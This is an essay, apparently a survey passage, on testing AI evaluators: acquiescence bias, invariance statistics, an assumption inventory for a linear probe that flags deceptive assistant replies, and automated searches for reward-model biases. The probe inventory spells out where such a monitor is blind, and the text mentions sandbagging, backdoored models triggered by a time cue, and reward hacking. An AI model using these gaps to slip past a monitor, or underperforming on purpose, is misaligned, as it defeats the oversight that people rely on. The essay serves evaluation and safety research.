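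Language models often agree with both a statement and its opposite. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites earlier research that found pervasive acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Sühr and colleagues also cite earlier work that found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions. Ordinary scoring can hide it. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to a statement and 4 to its opposite gets 4 and 2 after reversal, which average 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like a typical person.

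Adding the answers before reversing them reveals the problem, because 4 and 4 make 8 instead of 6. One such pair is weak evidence, since few statements have an exact opposite and someone can be quiet at work and talkative at home. Totals consistently above 6 across many pairs are much harder to explain by wording.

Consistent answers may still be uninformative, as with probes trained only on consistency. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviours such as refusing too readily or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and reverse-worded about half of the direct statements. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The scales were highly reliable, but their correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour averaged only 0.09. The only partial exception was verbosity, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero.

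### Tolerance, sample size and many tests

Most uses don't require exact invariance, and with enough items a test will reject it over a trivial effect. Evaluators should therefore choose a tolerance in advance, based on the decision the score will inform. A 2-point order effect matters when two models are 3 points apart but not when they are 20 points apart. As with the 5-point margin for judge models, the confidence interval supports the invariance only if it lies entirely within the tolerance. If it crosses the tolerance, the result is unclear.

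In the 14–4 example, the net preference for the first position is 10 points (10 answers out of 100), with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. It is therefore unclear whether the preference exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, even though the sign test gave a p-value of 0.03. Narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about 1,700 questions if answers kept changing at the same rate.

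The sign test also needs at least six changed answers to get p below 0.05. With only five, p is 0.06 even when all five favour the same position. To show that changes are rare, an evaluator needs many items, few of which change. If none of 300 answers changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats the question as the unit of analysis because answers to the same question are not independent. The paper gives a standard formula for the resulting loss of information, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 questions, ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 182 independent ones.

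With a fixed budget, varying the order may also be better than repeating the same one. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with people 60.9% of the time with six samples in one order and 62.5% with three in each of two orders, at the same cost. The difference is small, and an evaluator still needs some repeats to measure random variation. In one test they cite, even a model set to always choose the most likely text produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs.

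Testing many invariances at once also makes false rejections more likely. If an evaluator tests 36 true invariances independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 84%. Holm's method keeps this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with m tests, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Contreras used it on 25 correlations between the new scales and an ordinary personality test. The largest correlation was 0.53, which for 25 models has a p-value of about 0.006 when tested alone. The threshold for the smallest of 25 p-values is 0.002, so none of the correlations counted as significant.

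The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so it is better to test a few well-chosen relations than every available one. Terragni advises developers to start with five to ten that suit their system and to track the failure rates over time. If they keep the same test inputs, false alarms caused by a faulty change to an input will tend to recur in every version of the system, so a sudden rise in failures is more likely to come from a change in the model or its prompt.

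## Finding invariances nobody has written down

A metamorphic or randomization test checks a transformation that someone has chosen, so a catalogue of such tests cannot reveal an assumption that none of its authors has thought of. For example, developers routinely check reward models for a preference for length or flattery. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that a leading reward model also prefers triple spaces, which few people would think to test for.

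Researchers can look for unlisted assumptions by inferring them from a tool's design, by having a program propose features and then testing those features with controlled edits, or by estimating from data which transformations leave a function unchanged.

### An inventory for one monitor

To find a tool's unwritten invariance assumptions, an evaluator lists every setting that stays constant, all the information the tool discards, and every change that leaves its training loss the same.

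Suppose a developer wants to flag deceptive replies from an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B. The developer collects 1,000 English replies, half honest and half deceptive, and gets the deceptive ones by asking the model to play a dishonest character. The developer then trains a linear probe to distinguish the two halves, using the 4,096 activations at layer 16 on each reply's last token. The monitor flags a reply when the probe's score, w · (h − μ), exceeds a fixed threshold.

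| Source | Detail | What the monitor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | Layer 16 | Other layers would give the same verdicts |
| Held constant | Last token of the reply | Small talk after a lie makes no difference |
| Held constant | English text, one system prompt | Language and instructions make no difference |
| Held constant | The model's weights and number format | Updating or compressing the model makes no difference |
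| Held constant | Threshold and average μ | Scores in use centre where they did in training |
| Discarded | Earlier replies in the conversation | Each reply can be judged alone |
| Discarded | How far a score exceeds the threshold | Narrow and clear alarms deserve the same response |
| Same loss | Reordering the training replies | Replies are unrelated, even from one conversation |
| Same loss | Exchanging the scores of two deceptive replies | Missing a serious lie is no worse than missing a trivial one |
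| Same loss | Reading the label as "role-played" instead of "deceptive" | The two also go together in real use |
| Same loss | Adding to w a direction in which the training replies don't vary | Such directions carry no information about deception |

The last row covers most of the space of activations. Once the developer subtracts their average, 1,000 replies can vary in at most 999 independent directions. That leaves at least 3,097 directions in which the training replies do not differ. Adding any of these to w does not change the training scores or the loss. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which gives all these directions a weight of zero. If deception in French shows up only along one of them, the monitor's score will not change.

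Each row suggests a test, such as translating the replies or adding small talk after a lie. The developer can start with the rows where real use will differ most from training.

Logs can reveal discarded information that isn't obvious from the design, such as the answer options missing from Gringras's map-reduce scaffold. But an inventory includes only the choices its author recognises as choices. A researcher who has only worked with ordinary transformers might not think to list the architecture.

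### A duty to declare assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

They list ten assumptions and say the list is not exhaustive. Three concern existing models: that evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. The other seven concern forecasts about future models. One is that, as training compute increases, warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before a dangerous ability emerges.

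Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts on the threat and test non-public versions of a model that lack safety training. They see no clear way to justify the same assumptions for harm that a model causes on its own, because the model might find routes that people miss or underperform on purpose. They also say nobody can robustly justify the assumption about early warning signs.

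For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They judge that this rule would now stop any such project whose safety case relies on evaluations to rule out autonomous harm. People who think the benefits of continuing outweigh the risk will therefore reject the rule, but they could still accept the duty to declare assumptions.

The proposal also lets developers state assumptions too broadly. "Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities" covers dozens of smaller assumptions about prompts, scaffolds and scoring, and a developer could defend it at length without mentioning any of them. An inventory like the one above would be easier to check, but neither the proposal nor an inventory would expose an assumption that both the developer and the reviewers had missed. Publication can also conflict with security, so Barnett and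 Thiergart would allow developers to withhold details that might alert attackers to new threats.

Preregistration, which Gringras used, is a narrower, voluntary form of declaration. It does not require a justification for each assumption, and a missing justification does not block a model's release.

### Proposing features and removing them

A program can suggest features that its users have not considered. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can check every example automatically.

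Ravuru and Srivastava's main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to label each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and patterns with faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether each pattern was associated with a particular label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten best.

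To test whether a classifier relied on any of these ten patterns in the data, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label without being told what it should be. The researchers concluded that the classifier relied on the pattern if its probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

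The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association. BERT and RoBERTa are small language models from 2018 and 2019.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
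| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | Yes | Not confirmed |
| "Always" in the first, "never" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They did not confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio for either model, so a strong association in the data does not establish that a model uses the pattern. The models may still use this one, because the test had only 27 edited examples and therefore about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT.

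A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits, half of them from a second dataset. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. But when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of each pattern may include some of the effects of the others.

On two sets of film reviews, the program found words such as "superb" that were strongly associated with the label, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. They take this as a sign that the check works. Another, simpler explanation is that the edited review had to remain positive, so it still contained other positive wording for the classifier to use.

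### Length and formatting in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps on the six parts of RewardBench2, comparing preferred with rejected replies.

| Part | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Reply over 300 words | Rejection | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejection | 6.1 |
| Safety | Request about personal information, reply with a refusal phrase | Preference | 161 |
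| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preference | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preference | 2.8 |
| Ties | Reply much longer than the prompt | Rejection | 2.0 |

In the Focus part, 82% of replies over 300 words were rejected. The odds ratio implies about 42% for shorter replies. In the sixth part, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant.

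Ravuru and Srivastava are partly wrong to say that the program recovered known reward-model biases without being told to look for them. The prompt template for GPT-4o lists text length, sentence count and punctuation density as example patterns, so it did suggest length, although it doesn't mention bullet points or headings. The experiment also didn't use a reward model. It shows that a reward model could score well on the Focus part by preferring short replies, which is a weakness of the benchmark. Finding out whether any reward model does this would require edits like those made for BERT.

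They describe the result for Ties as recovering the correlation between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues found. But that correlation was positive, while the longer replies in Ties tend to be the rejected ones.

### Searching a reward model directly

Wang and colleagues tested a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A language model reads replies with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other models then rewrite replies to add or remove each feature. The search keeps the features that the reward model favors most and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favors least, then generates variations on them. The prompt does not mention that the aim is to find biases, to discourage the proposing model from listing well-known ones.

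This process found the preference for triple spaces. One sampled reply contained a typo, so the proposing model suggested spelling errors as a feature. Adding them lowered the average reward by 0.40, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. Across 20 topics, 17 candidates reached the final test, which used new prompts and rewrites by three models, and ten passed. The search can find unexpected biases, but many of its candidates fail on new data.

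*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose such features in a single step. This explainer reads two replies to the same prompt and suggests what made the reward model score one higher, for example that it "restates the original equation before solving it". A rewriting model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the reward rises for the reply that gained the behaviour and falls for the one that lost it. *RewardExplainer* then trains the explainer to prefer passing suggestions to failing ones.

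They tested the method on 300 new pairs of replies, with three suggestions for each pair. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the suggestions from the best trained explainer passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% from GPT-4o. For two other reward models, the best trained explainers reached 41.4% and 45.3%, compared with 35.0% and 38.1% for GPT-4o. Training helped, but more than half of the suggestions still failed. The standard is also low, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often and independently, a quarter of the suggestions would pass by chance.

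The edits sometimes change more than the intended feature. In one example, the feature is answering directly, and the question is why cattle can fly. The original reply was confused and referred to cattle's wings. The rewriting model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which made the reply more direct but also added a clear and correct statement. The reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Two judge models gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary, although one of them had also written the edits.

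To find biases, He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept suggestions that passed in both directions and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 grouped these into six features: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The discovery was partly prompted, because the instructions for producing the explainer's initial training examples mention unnecessary length, prestige language, and confidence as possible shortcuts.

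He and colleagues then added such features to rejected replies and retrained each reward model on a mix of the resulting pairs and ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
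| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Training on the same amount of ordinary data produces more than half of each gain. The edited pairs add 2 to 3 points for the two older models and 0.4 for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 for the other two. He and colleagues did not train policies with the repaired reward models, so bias substitution remains possible.

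Other papers use different search methods. *BiasScope* (2026) applies the approach to judge models. It adds known biases to answers, prompts the judge to explain its mistakes, and uses a second model to look for new biases in the explanations. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model to guide the search for its own failures, without a list of features. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable scoring guide that people can inspect for unintended preferences.

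### Estimating a symmetry group from data

A statistician can look for the largest set of transformations that leave a function unchanged, instead of testing features one by one. Because these transformations form a group, a few tests can settle many cases.

Suppose a judge model reads three documents and gives them a single score, and an evaluator wants to know which reorderings change the score. The documents have six possible orders, including the original. The evaluator finds that swapping the first two documents leaves the score unchanged, but swapping the last two changes it.

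The other reorderings don't need to be tested. If moving every document along one place also left the score unchanged, so would any combination of that move with the harmless swap. These combinations produce all six orders, including the swap of the last two documents, which does change the score. The same reasoning rules out a harmless swap of the first and last documents. Swapping the first two is therefore the only harmless reordering, so the score depends on which document comes last.

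Christie and Aston (2023), in *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method for noisy data. They prove that every function has a unique largest group of symmetries within any group the researcher searches, and that, with a suitable test and enough data, the method will almost never report too much symmetry.

Small samples are more of a problem. The method treats a symmetry as present unless a test rejects it, so when too little data makes the test weak, a function looks more invariant than it is. In a simulation with two-dimensional data and the eight symmetries of a square, the main test led to the right group in 25% of runs with 20 data points and 96% with 100. With ten dimensions, it never found the right group, even with 500 points, while a slower test succeeded in 56.5% of runs. By comparison, the activations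 of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. *Symmetry* (2024) adds that nobody knows how quickly the method's estimates improve with more data.

The researcher also has to choose the group to search. Christie and Aston simulated a function with a rotational symmetry about an axis slightly tilted from the one on their list. With 200 points, the method always reported that the function had none of the listed symmetries. This was correct, but it didn't reveal the symmetry about the tilted axis.

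Later methods extend the idea. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) shows how to find an unknown symmetry group within a known finite group in reasonable computing time. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) handles continuous transformations, and *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) tests another method on synthetic data and simulated physics.

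None of these works estimates the symmetries of a judge model, reward model or probe. The closest research on language models has different aims. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a symmetry in the training data reappears in the model's internal geometry. For example, if the days of the week form a cycle in the data, they also form one in the geometry. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) builds known symmetries into a transformer to make it easier to interpret.

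The order of answer options would be a natural place to start. The 24 reorderings of four options form a group with 30 subgroups, and evaluators can produce as much data as their budget allows. They would have to adapt the methods to accept approximate invariance, since a language model is rarely exactly invariant. Paraphrase would be much harder, because rewordings do not form a group.

### What a search can miss

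No finite set of checks can prove that a model is invariant on all inputs, because a model could pass every check and behave differently elsewhere. For instance, the models that Santos-Grueiro trained to write insecure code after a time cue would pass any test that lacked the cue. Even a tool with 20 settings of two values each has more than a million configurations to check. Evaluators can be certain of an invariance only when they build it into the tool, for example by having it score each reply without seeing the other replies.

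Automated searches can also miss a bias that the models running them share. Wang and colleagues count a preference as a bias only if their judge model disfavours the feature, so their search will discard a preference for confident wording if the reward model and the judge share it. The search by He and colleagues instead requires the reward model's preferences to differ from people's, but this excludes preferences that people share, such as one for longer replies. Using models from several developers, as Wang and colleagues did for rewriting, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because those models may have learned from similar data.

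Researchers can measure part of what a search misses by giving a model an artificial bias and checking whether the search finds it, as Wang and colleagues did. This only tests for kinds of bias that someone thought to add. A search is also limited to biases that its proposals can express. Ravuru and Srivastava's program, for example, can express "more than three bullet points" as a line of code, but not a condescending tone.

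Some dependences that a search finds are legitimate. In RewardBench2's safety part, refusal phrases are common in preferred replies partly because refusing is often the right response to harmful requests. He et al. found that RM-Mistral-7B rewards correcting a false premise and warning about risks, which most developers would want to keep. Ravuru and Srivastava's program also proposed ten patterns for classifiers of toxic comments. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 49 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The program lists both patterns as spurious, but an insult, unlike a mention of someone's race, is good evidence that a comment is toxic.
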